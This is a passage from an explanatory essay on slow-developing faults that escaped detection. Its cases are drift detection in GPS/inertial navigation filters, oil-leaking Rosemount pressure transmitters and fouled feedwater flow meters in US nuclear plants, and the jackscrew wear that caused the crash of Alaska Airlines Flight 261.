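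In *A Performance Analysis of a Tightly Coupled GPS/Inertial System*, Lee and O'Laughlin explain that the filter tends to adapt to a slow drift as if it were a natural error in position or velocity, so the drift can pull the position off course unnoticed. They did the study for a working group that was writing standards for such equipment. Members of the group generally agreed that drift rates between 0.1 and 2 metres per second were the worst case, but disagreed on whether equipment could detect the slower drifts with the required probability of 99.9% when no spare satellites were in view.

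In the simulations, an aircraft flies straight and level at 500 knots. After an hour, Lee and O'Laughlin switch off two satellites, leaving too few to cross-check the GPS measurements reliably, and add a steadily growing error to the measured distance to a third. The filter updates every 2.5 minutes, using measurements averaged over that period. When the error grows at 2 metres per second, the innovation rises well beyond its normal spread. At 0.2 metres per second or less, it stays within about one or two standard deviations, so checking each innovation separately misses the fault.

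They then tried two more elaborate methods. The Extrapolation Method, which the manufacturer Litton had built into a certified navigation system called AIME, averages the innovations over 10 and 30 minutes as well as checking the latest one. This helps because a slow ramp leaves a small but lasting shift in the innovation. The Solution Separation Method, from Honeywell, runs several filters in parallel, each leaving out one satellite, and compares their positions with that of the full filter. The filter that leaves out the faulty satellite doesn't follow its drift. Both methods had about the same delays:

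| Drift rate | Detection delay | Distance error at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | about 25 minutes | about 150 m |
| 0.5 m/s | about 10 minutes | about 300 m |
| 2.0 m/s | about 5 minutes | about 600 m |

The last column is the drift rate multiplied by the delay, and refers to the satellite's distance, not the aircraft's position. At 0.1 metres per second, the 10-minute and 30-minute averages crossed the threshold, but the 2.5-minute average never did. The plots leave out measurement noise to isolate the filter's response to the ramp, so real delays would scatter around these values.

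Detection took longer with fewer satellites. In one run, a ramp of 0.5 metres per second began ten minutes after the number of healthy satellites fell to three. Solution separation took 32.5 minutes to detect it and extrapolation took 40, and by then the distance error had reached roughly 1,000 to 1,200 metres. Lee and O'Laughlin suspect that both methods may suffer whenever fewer than four satellites are visible, but say this needs more analysis.

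Neither method was clearly better. Solution separation calculates a limit on the position error, with a mathematical guarantee that the alarm sounds with 99.9% probability if the error exceeds that limit. But in the run with the 0.1 metre-per-second ramp, the limit grew to 1,700 metres after the system excluded the faulty satellite. The landing approach in question permits only 555 metres, so it would have been unavailable for almost 45 minutes. The extrapolation method's limit grew to little more than 400 metres, but it has no theoretical guarantee. Litton reported that extensive simulations had confirmed it; Lee and O'Laughlin had too few runs to verify this. They also leave open whether a ramp slower than 0.1 metres per second could escape detection if satellites were missing for an hour or so. They consider this less serious than it sounds, partly because the slower the ramp, the more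 likely it is to be detected first by the ground stations that control GPS, which provide an independent measurement, like the second thermometer.

A Litton patent, *Integrated inertial/GPS navigation system*, describes the main problem as a slow GPS failure contaminating the combined position before anyone detects it. Its method, AIME, analyses the innovations over long intervals before applying corrections. It applies them outside the inertial system, so the inertial output remains a reference that the faulty satellite cannot alter. This reference is good only for a limited time because the inertial error grows.

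Contamination can also make it hard to find the faulty satellite. *Fault Detection and Exclusion Method for a Deeply Integrated BDS/INS System* reports a simulated ramp of 1 metre per second on one Chinese BeiDou satellite. The error spread through the filter to the other channels, and some healthy channels soon showed larger errors than the faulty one. Lee and O'Laughlin's methods identified the right satellite in every case, probably because each method used parallel filters that each left out one satellite.

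### How long should the window be?

Quartararo and Langel (2022) show in *Detecting Slowly Accumulating Faults Using a Bank of Cumulative Innovations Monitors* why averaging over the whole flight works poorly, even if averaging over 30 minutes works better than averaging over 10. They compare three monitors on a simulated aircraft: one that checks only the current innovation, one that adds up squared innovations from the start of the flight, and one that combines the current-innovation check with a bank of 60 windows from 10 seconds to 10 minutes long.

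The fault starts after 20 minutes of healthy flight and pulls the measured height away from the true height at an accelerating rate. They chose this shape because it seems particularly hard to detect with inertial sensors, which fits the point about filters that learn a slope. Each fault takes its name from the error after ten minutes, and each combination of fault and sensor had 100 runs. With aviation-grade inertial sensors, the highest share of runs in which each monitor was in alarm at any one time was:

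| Height error after ten minutes | Current innovation only | Sum since the start | Bank of windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| 500 m | 2% | 8% | 100% |
| 750 m | 19% | 48% | 100% |
| 1,000 m | 84% | 100% | 100% |

The bank reached a 99% detection rate for the 750-metre fault in about a minute, when the height was only 8 metres off. For the 500-metre fault it took 130 seconds, and the height was by then 23 metres off. For the 250-metre fault, even the best monitors reached a detection rate of only 8%.

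A fault doesn't necessarily become easier to detect with time. In a separate calculation with cheaper inertial sensors, the bank's probability of detecting the 1,000-metre and 1,500-metre faults rose for about 100 seconds after the fault began and then fell. Quartararo and Langel explain that the filter's estimate had begun to follow the faulty trajectory by then, so the innovations shrank. Their simulation kept feeding the faulty measurements to the filter even after an alarm, whereas real equipment would try to exclude them. But without an alarm, real equipment would keep using them too, so a fault that isn't detected in the first minutes has a good chance of going unnoticed.

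Adding up everything since the start has two weaknesses. Healthy readings from before the fault contribute noise but no evidence, and model error, here a wrong assumed noise variance, accumulates. Suppose each reading has eight components and the assumed variance is wrong by 4%. This moves the expected sum of squares by 0.08 standard deviations for one reading, which is too little to notice, but by 2.5 standard deviations for 1,000 readings. In Quartararo and Langel's example, a 4% error in one direction eventually multiplies the false-alarm rate by about a hundred, while a 4% error in the other direction divides it by about a thousand and makes faults harder to detect.

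Their simulations seem to support this. With the cheaper inertial sensors and a 3,500-metre fault, the current innovation alone detected the fault in every run, but the sum since the start never detected it in more than 2% of runs. They suggest model error as one possible explanation, but not the only one, because long sums had lost some sensitivity even when the model was exact. The bank avoids the worst of the problem by limiting every window to ten minutes, but this leaves it with little protection against a fault that takes an hour to become visible.

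Another remedy is to monitor how fast the test statistic grows. In the 2007 thesis *Improved integrity algorithms for integrated GPS/INS systems*, Bhatti found that existing methods took too long to detect slowly growing errors. An algorithm that monitors this growth rate cut the worst-case detection time by 40%.

Newer systems detect the same rate of drift much faster. *Multi-Source, Fault-Tolerant, and Robust Navigation Method for Tightly Coupled GNSS/5G/IMU System*, published in 2025, reports alarms after 36 to 42 seconds when a satellite and a 5G base station both drifted by 0.1 metres per second. Detection at that rate took about 25 minutes in Lee and O'Laughlin's simulations. The comparison is loose because the two set-ups differ in their sensors and update rates, but part of the gap probably comes from the normal errors each filter had to be designed to handle. For Lee and O'Laughlin's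 filter, these included Selective Availability, a slowly varying error that the United States deliberately added to civilian GPS signals until 2000. The filter estimated a separate bias for each satellite to absorb this harmless drift, and those estimates could also absorb the drift of a failing clock.

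## How did slow sensor faults escape the checks in nuclear plants?

Nuclear plants measure each important quantity with several sensors and usually calibrate them during refuelling shutdowns. Neither precaution reliably caught two slow faults that affected many American reactors in the 1980s and 1990s. In one, pressure transmitters leaked oil. In the other, deposits made flow meters read high, and the instruments that plants bought to correct this added new errors.

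### Oil leaks in pressure transmitters

A pressure transmitter turns pressure into an electrical signal. In the type Rosemount supplied to nuclear plants, the fluid in the pipe presses on an outer diaphragm, sealed-in oil carries the pressure to an inner diaphragm, and electronics measure the inner diaphragm's movement. If oil leaks out, the inner diaphragm no longer follows the pressure properly.

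Several of these transmitters failed at Millstone Unit 3 in Connecticut between March and October 1987. Rosemount found that a glass-to-metal seal inside the sensor had failed, which let the oil leak out very slowly. By March 1990, Rosemount had confirmed about 90 such failures. *Bulletin 90-01* (1990), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent to all reactor operators that month, says the true number may be higher. Nobody could see a leak without destroying the sensor, and NRC staff had found other transmitters with the same symptoms that plants may never have reported to Rosemount.

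The earliest symptom was a sustained drift in the reading. Closer to failure, the small natural fluctuations in the signal, known as process noise, could change in size or become lopsided, and the transmitter could respond slowly to a change in pressure or fail to follow it. But most pressures hardly change in a reactor at steady full power, so a transmitter that could no longer follow a change might keep showing a plausible reading until the pressure moved, perhaps during an accident it was meant to detect.

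Electronic faults were easier to find because they showed up in the readings or in periodic tests. A sudden sensor fault can even shut the reactor down. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 1, 2003* (2003) describes an example at Catawba Unit 1 in South Carolina, where one of the protection systems has four channels and shuts the reactor down when two of them signal a shutdown. Operators had already set one channel to signal a shutdown because of a temperature sensor problem, so when a pressure signal in a second channel suddenly dropped, the reactor shut down automatically.

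Calibration was meant to catch drift, but plants did it infrequently. Rosemount at first expected a leaking transmitter to fail within about 36 months of service, so a plant that calibrated every 18 months would test it only once or twice before then. Resetting the transmitter at each calibration can also hide slow drift. If it drifts by 0.4% of its range between calibrations and the tolerance is 1%, it passes every time, even though the drift adds up to 1.2% over three intervals. The NRC asked plants to review their past records, for example the last three calibrations, where a leak could show up as a series of shifts in the same direction.

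### Why the spare sensors gave limited protection

Redundancy works well against independent failures. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four transmitters has a 1% chance of having failed unnoticed, and the reactor shuts down if at least two of them signal a shutdown. If the failures are independent, the probability that three or more transmitters have failed and prevented a shutdown is about 4 in a million. If a shared cause always disables all four together, the probability is 1 in 100. Engineers call failures with a shared cause common-mode failures. The usual cross-check between sensors also misses drift of this kind, because sensors that drift together still give matching readings.

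A 1992 supplement to the NRC's *Bulletin 90-01* analysed an industry survey of Rosemount transmitter failures and found that high operating pressure was the most important factor, followed by time in service and then manufacturing batch. Four transmitters that measure the same pressure share the first factor, and they often share the second because plants tend to install them together. Their seals would not all leak at the same rate, so their readings would probably diverge sooner or later. But the operator would have less evidence of a fault than if one sensor were faulty and the other three were good.

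The NRC's *Issue 176* calls the oil loss a "potentially undetected means of common mode failure" that could disable automatic reactor protection and emergency systems. The NRC was concerned about what could happen; the confirmed failures were of individual transmitters.

### What the regulator asked for, and why it asked again

In 1990 the NRC asked plants to take transmitters from high-failure batches out of the systems that shut down the reactor or start emergency equipment. Plants had to put the remaining transmitters of the affected models under "enhanced surveillance". This meant looking for sustained drift, checking how each transmitter responded after a power change or disturbance, watching for sluggishness during calibration, and setting up a programme to detect changes in process noise.

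By December 1992 Rosemount had confirmed about 50 more failures. The list of suspect batches had grown from about 1,075 transmitters to about 1,700, and many failures came from batches that were not on the list. The NRC concluded that the actions taken in 1990 were not enough to ensure compliance with its rules, which require a protection system to be highly reliable and its failures to be easy to detect during operation. It also warned that the normal calibration interval might be too long to find a leak with high confidence, and that the surveillance had to be accurate enough to compare its results with the manufacturer's drift limits.

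The 1990 bulletin had left the frequency of surveillance to the plants. The supplement set intervals for transmitters made before July 1989, unless a plant replaced them:

| Normal operating pressure | Systems that shut down or protect the reactor | Other safety-related systems |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,500 psi | Monthly | Quarterly |
| 500 to 1,500 psi | Monthly in boiling water reactors; at least every 24 months in pressurised water reactors | At least every 24 months |
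| 500 psi or less | No enhanced surveillance | No enhanced surveillance |

The requirements loosened once a transmitter had worked long enough under pressure. Rosemount's limit was 60,000 or 130,000 psi-months, depending on the transmitter's range; a transmitter at 2,000 psi reaches the lower limit in 30 months. After that, medium-pressure transmitters could leave the programme, and plants could check high-pressure ones every 24 months if they justified the change. In 1990 the NRC had refused to rely on pressure and time in service, but the survey data changed its position. Transmitters that had passed 60,000 psi-months failed less often, presumably because most of those with bad seals had already failed.

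*Issue 176* reports that oil-loss failures fell significantly after the supplement, and the NRC closed the matter without new requirements. It's hard to say how much of the drop was due to surveillance, because plants also replaced many transmitters and Rosemount had improved its manufacturing and testing. By the end of 1992, only one failure had been found among transmitters made after July 1989. The drop therefore doesn't show how early the monthly checks caught a leak.

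### Flow meters that read high

A plant calculates its reactor's heat output from the water it pumps into the steam generators (or, in a boiling water reactor, into the reactor itself). EPRI's *Plant Support Engineering* (2007), a report that the Electric Power Research Institute commissioned from the French utility EDF, gives the formula:

reactor power = feedwater flow × (energy per kilogram of steam − energy per kilogram of feedwater) + heat gains and losses elsewhere

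In pressurised water reactors, feedwater flow accounts for at least 80% of the uncertainty in the power reading, so a flow reading that is 1% too high makes the power reading nearly 1% too high.

American plants measured the flow with venturis, sections of pipe with a narrow throat where the water speeds up and its pressure falls. Magnetite, an iron oxide, formed deposits on the walls that increased this pressure drop. The flow is proportional to the square root of the drop, so a 2% increase in the drop raised the reading by about 1%.

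For years, engineers could not explain how a thin layer could have this effect. Hedberg and Nilsson (2011), in *Venturi Fouling and What Can Cause an Overestimate of the Flow Rate*, studied an error of about 1% at Ringhals 3 in Sweden. The deposit would have had to be 0.5 mm thick to cause this by narrowing the throat, or as rough as 0.7 mm sand grains to cause it by friction, and inspections of the venturis had found neither. In simulations, only regular ripples in the magnetite had a large enough effect. Ripples in both the venturi and the pipe raised the reading by 0.8%, ripples in the venturi alone raised it by 1.1%, and ripples in the pipe alone lowered it by 1.2%. Cleaning only the venturi could therefore turn an overestimate into an underestimate. The evidence for ripples comes from calculations, but whether or not they are the cause, a plant could not correct the reading just by measuring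 the deposit's thickness.

Feedback also hid the fault. Operators keep the indicated power at or below the licensed limit, so as the reading crept up, they reduced the real power, just as the controller of the heated tank let the water cool while the drifting thermometer stayed at 60 °C. Indicated flow stayed at 100%, so losses of 0.5% to 3% often went unnoticed, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. According to the EPRI report, the typical loss from 1990 to 1996 was 2%, or 20 megawatts of electricity per reactor. By its estimate, even a 1% error costs a 1,200-megawatt plant nearly $3.5 million a year.

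This was an economic problem because the plants were producing less heat than their operators thought. American rules normally required accident analyses to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power, to allow for measurement error. A reading that was 1% too low would have used half of this allowance, but one that was too high used none of it.

### Corrections that went too far

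To recover the lost output, plants turned to ultrasonic flow meters, which deposits do not affect in the same way. One widely used make, Crossflow, clamps to the outside of the pipe and measures how fast turbulence patterns in the water move past. A plant could keep its venturis, compare their readings with the ultrasonic meter's, and multiply the venturi readings by a correction factor.

*AMAG Feedwater Measurement Primer*, a guide by Zuffa and Smith, two Illinois state nuclear safety officials, gives an example. The true flow is 4.00 million pounds an hour, but fouling makes the venturi read 4.04 million. The ultrasonic meter reads 3.99 million, so the correction factor is 3.99/4.04 = 0.988. The indicated power drops from 100% to 98.8%, and the operators raise the real power until the indication is back near 100%. Because the ultrasonic reading is 0.25% low, which is within the meter's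 claimed error of 0.5%, the reactor ends up 0.25% above its limit if nothing else is wrong.

The error was larger at four reactors in Illinois. Their operator, Exelon, began using Crossflow meters to correct the venturis at the Braidwood plant in May 1999 and at the Byron plant in June. The NRC learned of doubts about the meters' accuracy in late 2002, according to its *Morning Report for March 4, 2004*. An internal staff note, *SRXB #3*, records that NRC reviewers concluded in January 2003 that the meters had caused overpower, but the reactors did not begin to reduce power until late August.

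Exelon compared an ultrasonic flow reading on Byron 1's main feedwater pipe with the sum of readings on the four pipes that branch from it. The two totals should have matched but didn't, and some of the signals also looked abnormal. According to NRC event reports, the reactors may have exceeded their power limits by about 1.5% at Byron 1, about 0.6% at Byron 2 and up to 0.8% at Braidwood 2. Byron 1's limit was 3,586.6 megawatts of heat, so 1.5% is about 54 megawatts. Byron returned to uncorrected venturi readings, and Braidwood 2 stopped applying the correction on the two feedwater lines with noisy signals.

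This comparison found an error even though the meters were of the same make, because the noise varied between places on the pipes. It would not have found an error that affected every meter equally. Braidwood 1's meters passed the same test and stayed in service, but Exelon later removed them too. Some other plants had to inject a radioactive tracer into the water to show how far off their ultrasonic meters were.

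The EPRI report cites 14 overpower incidents at American plants from 2000 to 2003, as counted by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry safety body. One plant ran at 102.7% of its permitted power for 15 months. EPRI attributes the incidents largely to vendors and operators who did not yet understand the ultrasonic technology well enough. INPO found that staff relied too heavily on vendors' expertise, did not rigorously compare reactor power with other plant measurements, and missed several chances over three years to find the problem. An internal NRC note from 2007 lists six plants where Crossflow caused overpower. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because INPO counted incidents from all causes and the NRC counted plants with one make of meter.

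### How serious was the overpower?

The NRC (2007) considered its safety significance low. Running a few percent above the limit would only slightly worsen the consequences of an accident, because the accident analyses contained other cautious assumptions and their results were well within the acceptance limits.

But some plants also used ultrasonic meters to raise their licensed power, which used up part of the 2% allowance. Since 2000 the NRC had let a plant assume a smaller measurement error if it could justify one. A plant that justified an error of 0.5% instead of 2% could raise its licensed power by 1.5% and stay within the 102% assumed in the accident analysis. If it then exceeded its new limit by 1.5%, as Byron 1 may have exceeded its own, it would be running at about 103% of its original licensed power. Byron had not requested such an increase, so it still had the full 2% allowance.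 Of the 30 American reactors that used Crossflow in early 2004, 13 had used it to increase their licensed power. The other 17 only corrected their venturis, and the NRC had not specifically reviewed those installations.

In September 2007 the NRC suspended its approval of Crossflow for new and future use. The NRC objected that the vendor, Westinghouse, assumed a laboratory calibration would remain valid in a plant, where pipes and flow patterns differ. The meter also was not periodically calibrated in the plant against an instrument traceable to a national standard, so nobody could be sure that its error stayed within the claimed bound. Plants already using the meter could continue, but the NRC expected them to review the new information and correct any deficiencies. Caldon's competing ultrasonic meter remained approved.

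French plants had a similar problem without ultrasonic meters. They calculated reactor power from the flow measured by orifice plates, which are discs with a sharp-edged hole, and used venturis for control. The orifice plates had worked without error until 2002, when magnetite began to build up on the edges of some of them. The deposit made the flow read low, by up to 1% at the end of a fuel cycle, so the reactors produced more heat than their operators thought. Six or seven reactors were affected (the EPRI report gives both numbers). The venturis on the same lines could drift to read up to 2.5% high. In the worst case the two would disagree by about 3.5%, which should be easier to see than either error alone.

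Even so, the report says that detection came "quite late" in both countries, when the discrepancies were too large to dismiss as measurement uncertainty. Late detection is expected when a check compares a slow drift with a wide error band. Several plants now compare the calculated power with measurements that do not depend on the flow meter, such as the steam pressure at the turbine. The River Bend plant in Louisiana turns 16 measurements into separate estimates of reactor power and gives more weight to the more certain ones. But it compares each measurement with a value recorded when nobody suspected any drift, so an error already present then would become part of the reference.

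### The present rules on transmitter calibration

Since the Rosemount case, the NRC has come to accept continuous comparison of sensors as a reason to calibrate them less often. It approved the general idea in 2000, but with 14 conditions. The Department of Energy's *AMS Corporation* (2018) reports that the industry found a few of these conditions too restrictive and expensive, and did not use the method. The department's *Optimization of Calibration Intervals of Nuclear Plant Pressure Transmitters* (2023) reports that the NRC approved a new version from Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS) in August 2021. AMS says that six reactors have since received permission to use this version and that the company has submitted further applications.

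The *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* describes drift monitoring, in which a computer averages the readings of all transmitters that measure the same quantity and calculates how far each one is from the average. If a transmitter deviates by more than a preset limit, the plant checks its calibration at a later shutdown. The others can skip their routine calibration. The limit has to be stricter than the tolerance in the plant's safety calculations, but not so strict that it constantly flags healthy transmitters. The plant separately analyzes the signal's noise to look for sluggish transmitters, because drift monitoring has only a limited ability to detect them.

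For a group of four, simple arithmetic shows what a comparison with the average can detect. Let the drifting transmitters all be off by d and the others be accurate:

| Number drifting | Distance of drifting transmitters from average | Distance of accurate transmitters from average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75d | 0.25d |
| 2 | 0.5d | 0.5d |
| 3 | 0.25d | 0.75d |
| 4 | 0 | none left |

If two of the four transmitters drift, comparing their readings shows that something is wrong but not which pair to trust. If three drift, the comparison flags the accurate one first. If all four drift equally, their readings still agree, so the comparison detects no fault.

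NRC staff raised this last possibility during the review. AMS responded with hundreds of comparisons between its method and later calibrations, none of which showed common-mode drift. It had also not appeared at Sizewell B, a British plant that has used such monitoring for many fuel cycles. This evidence is useful because the manual calibrations provided an independent reference, but it cannot rule out a rare problem. Even 300 independent comparisons with no cases would be compatible with a true rate of about 1%, and transmitters in the same group are not independent.

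In the Sizewell B data, the method agreed with manual calibration on individual transmitters in 81.8% of cases. In 17.7% it flagged a transmitter that didn't need adjustment, which would have led to an unnecessary calibration. In about 0.5% it missed one that manual calibration found to be bad. Because most transmitters are healthy, the miss rate among those that need adjustment is higher than 0.5%. If about 10% need it, as records from the American plant McGuire suggest, the method would miss roughly one in twenty of them. The draft evaluation accepts AMS's argument that human error in conventional calibration would have caused more mistakes.

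To deal with common-mode drift, the method requires the plant to calibrate at least one transmitter in each group after a fixed maximum interval, called a backstop. The backstop is shorter for groups that seem more prone to drifting together. If the whole group has drifted, the calibrated transmitter will be off by about as much as the others, so one test can reveal the shared drift, but nothing reveals it before then. If every transmitter in a group drifted by 0.1% of range a month, like the imaginary sensor, a 24-month backstop would let the shared error reach 2.4% before anyone checked a transmitter against an outside standard.

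## How did actuator wear escape inspection on Alaska Airlines Flight 261?

Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-83, was flying from Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, to San Francisco on 31 January 2000 when the worn threads of a nut in its tail gave way. The plane crashed into the Pacific, killing all 88 people on board. Mechanics had last measured the nut 28 months earlier and passed it. Inspections could be two and a half years apart, and the nut gave no reading between them, unlike a nuclear plant's transmitters, which give a continuous one.

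### A nut designed to wear

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing on an aircraft's tail. On MD-80 family aircraft such as the MD-83, the pilots or the autopilot tilt the stabiliser to balance the aircraft. A motor turns a long steel screw attached to the front of the stabiliser, and the screw moves up or down through a nut in the tail fin. This assembly is called a jackscrew. The nut is aluminium bronze, and the website BTW Media describes it as the part designed to wear.

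Only the actuator holds the front of the stabiliser in place, and its threads keep doing so almost until they fail, even when worn. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), stress in the threads stays low well past the permitted wear, and they start to bend and slip only at about 0.093 inch of wear. On the day of the crash, the system worked normally until the aircraft had climbed past 23,400 feet, so a monitor that compared the system's behaviour in flight with a model would probably have found nothing before then.

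Mechanics checked for jackscrew wear on the ground by measuring end play, which served in place of a residual. They use a restraining fixture to pull the stabiliser down, which reverses the load on the screw, and a dial gauge shows how far the screw moves within the nut. A new jackscrew has 0.003 to 0.010 inch of play, and anything above that is wear. The limit is 0.040 inch, about a millimetre. Douglas, the original manufacturer, chose it in 1967 after tests indicated that this much play would not cause vibration or structural problems. At the limit, the threads have lost about 22% of their original 0.15-inch thickness.

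How long this margin lasts depends on the wear rate. Douglas expected 0.001 inch of wear per 1,000 flight hours. If a new nut has 0.007 inch of play, the threads start to slip at an end play of about 0.100 inch. At that rate, a nut at the limit would take another 60,000 flight hours to reach this point.

A 1991 survey put the average wear rate for MD-80 nuts at 0.0013 inch per 1,000 hours, but the published results did not show how much individual aircraft varied. Some nuts had worn much faster. Six early ones wore at 0.0056 to 0.0073 inch per 1,000 hours, after which Douglas hardened the screws. In 1984 the company reported three more that had worn out in less than 6,000 hours, and blamed poor lubrication. The surveyed airlines lubricated their MD-80 jackscrews every 804 hours on average, but by 1996 Alaska did so only about every 2,550 hours, so the fleet average was a poor guide to its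 aircraft.

### The readings of September 1997

The aircraft had flown 17,699 hours when it entered heavy maintenance in Oakland, California, on 26 September 1997. The next day a mechanic and an inspector measured an end play of 0.040 inch, exactly at the limit, and planned to replace the nut. The airline had no spare jackscrew in stock, and a replacement cost $80,000, according to the trade magazine AVM Mag. According to notes from the following shifts, staff looked for an engineering order that turned out to be for another aircraft model, and doubted that the aircraft would leave on time.

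On 30 September the lead mechanic on another shift crossed out the planned replacement because 0.040 inch was within limits, and ordered a new measurement. Five repeat measurements were all within 0.001 inch of 0.033 inch. The aircraft left at 3 a.m. on 2 October.

The inspector who had written the replacement order later told investigators that 0.040 inch was acceptable but "right on the edge", with another two years until the next check. The mechanic said he had never seen so much wear, even on aircraft three times as old. His comparison was about the rate of wear. If the nut had 0.007 inch of play when new, it had worn by 0.0015 to 0.0019 inch per 1,000 hours, depending on which reading was right, which is above average but not alarming. However, even at Douglas's expected rate, a reading of 0.033 inch would have grown to about 0.043 inch by the next check 9,550 hours later, exceeding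 the 0.040-inch limit even if nothing else went wrong.

The procedure required mechanics only to compare the reading with the limit, not to do this calculation. Until July 2000, airlines didn't have to record readings that passed. The manual for workshops that overhauled jackscrews called for a check every 1,000 hours if the end play was between 0.034 and 0.039 inch, but the manual for airlines did not.

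### How reliable was the measurement?

The five matching readings are weaker evidence than they seem, because an error in the tool or set-up affects every repeat. In February 2000, for example, mechanics measured another Alaska aircraft three times with the lowest torque that the procedure allowed and got 0.082 inch each time. With slightly more torque, still within the permitted range, they got about 0.052 inch, and a workbench check gave 0.048 inch. In 2002, two other jackscrews measured 0.001 inch on every repeat, probably because the mechanics had turned the fixture the wrong way.

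After the crash, the NTSB analysed 3,174 measurements from 1,493 aircraft. The correlation between the first and second readings on the same aircraft was 0.55, and between the second and third 0.42, so one reading accounted for only 31% and then 17% of the variation in the next. The correlations may be low partly because the aircraft were similar, since even a small measurement error lowers the correlation when most nuts are about equally worn. But readings on the aircraft also agreed poorly with workbench readings of the same jackscrews, and the NTSB found errors of up to 0.030 inch in either direction, which equals 30,000 hours of wear at the expected rate. At that rate, the 0.007 inch difference between the two readings of September 1997 equals 7,000 hours.

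Alaska's restraining fixture was another possible source of error. The NTSB concluded that the airline had made the fixture and that it did not meet Boeing's specifications, although Alaska maintained that it was a Douglas tool. Similar fixtures made by the airline sometimes gave measurements up to 0.005 inch too low. The NTSB could not determine whether this had happened in 1997.

### How many checks would the older interval have allowed?

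Inspections measure a slow fault only at intervals, and Alaska had kept lengthening those intervals. In 1985 it checked end play every 5,000 flight hours. By 1988 the interval was 26 months, then equal to about 6,400 hours. In 1996 it became 30 months, or about 9,550 hours, because the aircraft were also flying more each month. The manufacturer recommended 30 months or about 7,200 hours, whichever came first, but Alaska had no limit on hours. To support the 1996 extension, the airline had reviewed defects found on five aircraft, without considering the end-play check separately. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the extension.

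The nut in the wreckage had lost about 90% of its thread thickness, or 0.135 inch, before the rest sheared off. At the last check, in September 1997, it had lost only 0.026 to 0.033 inch, if the readings were accurate. The other 0.10 to 0.11 inch wore away over nearly 9,000 flight hours, at an average of about 0.012 inch per 1,000 hours, or twelve times the expected rate. BTW Media, citing the accident report, puts the wear at roughly ten times the expected rate.

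The table shows how many checks each interval would have allowed between September 1997 and the crash. The last column is calculated from a starting value of 0.033 inch, assuming a steady wear rate of 0.012 inch per 1,000 hours.

| Interval | Checks before the crash | End play at the first |
|---|---|---|
| 9,550 hours (Alaska, 1996) | 0 | – |
| 7,200 hours (manufacturer's recommendation) | 1 | 0.119 inch |
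| 5,000 hours (Alaska, 1985) | 1 | 0.093 inch |
| 3,600 hours (Douglas's original recommendation) | 2 | 0.076 inch |
| 2,000 hours (required after the crash) | 4 | 0.057 inch |

The 26-month interval would also have allowed one check, in late November 1999, about two months before the crash.

Alaska had the aircraft in heavy maintenance in January 1999, 4,708 flight hours after the last end-play check. Mechanics recorded that they lubricated the jackscrew, but an end-play check was not due, because the schedule required one only at every second heavy inspection. A check would have caught the wear unless most of it came later and at more than 0.0147 inch per 1,000 hours, the fastest rate the NTSB calculated for any other jackscrew. The wear rate may not have been steady, but even if the nut wore that fast from then on, the end play in January 1999 would have been about 0.079 inch, and a reading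 0.030 inch too low would still have exceeded the limit.

The delay formulas in the earlier sections assume frequent readings, but here the interval between checks matters as much as the threshold. A check is certain to fall between the wear limit and the danger point only if the nut takes at least one full interval to wear from one to the other. At the expected wear rate, this takes 60,000 hours, enough for six checks even at Alaska's longest interval. At 0.012 inch per 1,000 hours, it takes only about 5,000 hours, enough for one check at the 1985 interval but not at the 1996 one. If readings can be 0.030 inch too low, that time is halved, and even the 1985 interval doesn't guarantee a check that would catch the wear. The long interval, the poor measurement and the low assumed wear rate therefore made each other worse. A measurement error of a few thousandths of an inch would have mattered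 little if the nut had worn slowly or the next check had been soon, but the wear was fast and the next check was far off.

### What the parties concluded

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the FAA, gives the probable cause as a loss of pitch control after the nut's threads failed, and attributes the wear to insufficient lubrication by Alaska. It lists as contributing factors the longer intervals for lubrication and end-play checks, the FAA's approval of both, and the lack of a backup if the threads failed. The airline's records showed three lubrications after the September 1997 check, the last four months before the crash, but investigators found no usable grease on the working part of the screw or inside the nut. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, a review of the accident, adds that dry residue had plugged the passage that carries grease to the threads.

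Alaska Airlines blamed the type of grease, Aeroshell 33, and criticised the manufacturer's end-play procedure, but the NTSB ruled out the grease as the reason for the wear. The airline had switched all of its MD-80s to Aeroshell 33, yet the NTSB identified excessive wear rates in only three of its jackscrews, including the one that failed. The grease had been a plausible cause because the airline switched to it in December 1997, shortly after the last check. The airline was also the only one of 13 surveyed that used it on jackscrews. McDonnell Douglas had not objected to the change, but its laboratory tests were unfinished.

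Boeing, which had taken over the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blames inadequate lubrication combined with the airline's extended check interval in its *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission*. But the manufacturer's own recommended lubrication interval had grown from 600–900 hours to 3,600. The NTSB also judged, with hindsight, that the recommended end-play check interval of about 7,200 hours was too long.

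A long lubrication interval alone doesn't seem to explain the wear. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reports that five of Alaska's 34 MD-80s failed the wear test in inspections after the crash, while US Airways, which lubricated at the same 2,500-hour interval, had no reportable problems among 62 aircraft. The difference fits the NTSB's argument that the long interval was dangerous because it left less room for a missed or badly done lubrication.

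After the crash, the FAA ordered end-play checks every 2,000 hours, and lubrication and inspection every 650 hours. It argued that these intervals were short enough because a nut with more than 0.080 inch of play could still carry normal flight loads, and because rapid wear would leave visible metal particles in the grease. The NTSB disagreed and wanted at least two opportunities to find excessive wear before it became dangerous. On a Hawaiian Airlines DC-9 whose grease was contaminated with blasting grit, end play had grown from 0.010 to 0.048 inch in 2,582 hours. A nut wearing at that rate that passed one check at just under 0.040 inch would reach about 0.069 inch by the next check and 0.099 inch by the one after, so a single missed or faulty check could leave it close to failure.

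### Monitoring the wear rate

The NTSB recommended that airlines permanently record end-play measurements by aircraft and jackscrew serial number, calculate each aircraft's average wear rate, and investigate unusual rates. Wear rates can show differences that single end-play readings understate. One Alaska jackscrew had an end play of 0.042 inch after 19,960 hours, and another had 0.055 inch after 10,201 hours. The second reading is about a third higher, but if both nuts had 0.007 inch of play when new, the second had worn nearly three times as fast. Alaska's existing reliability programme tracked replacements, and it recorded none for MD-80 jackscrews until 1999.

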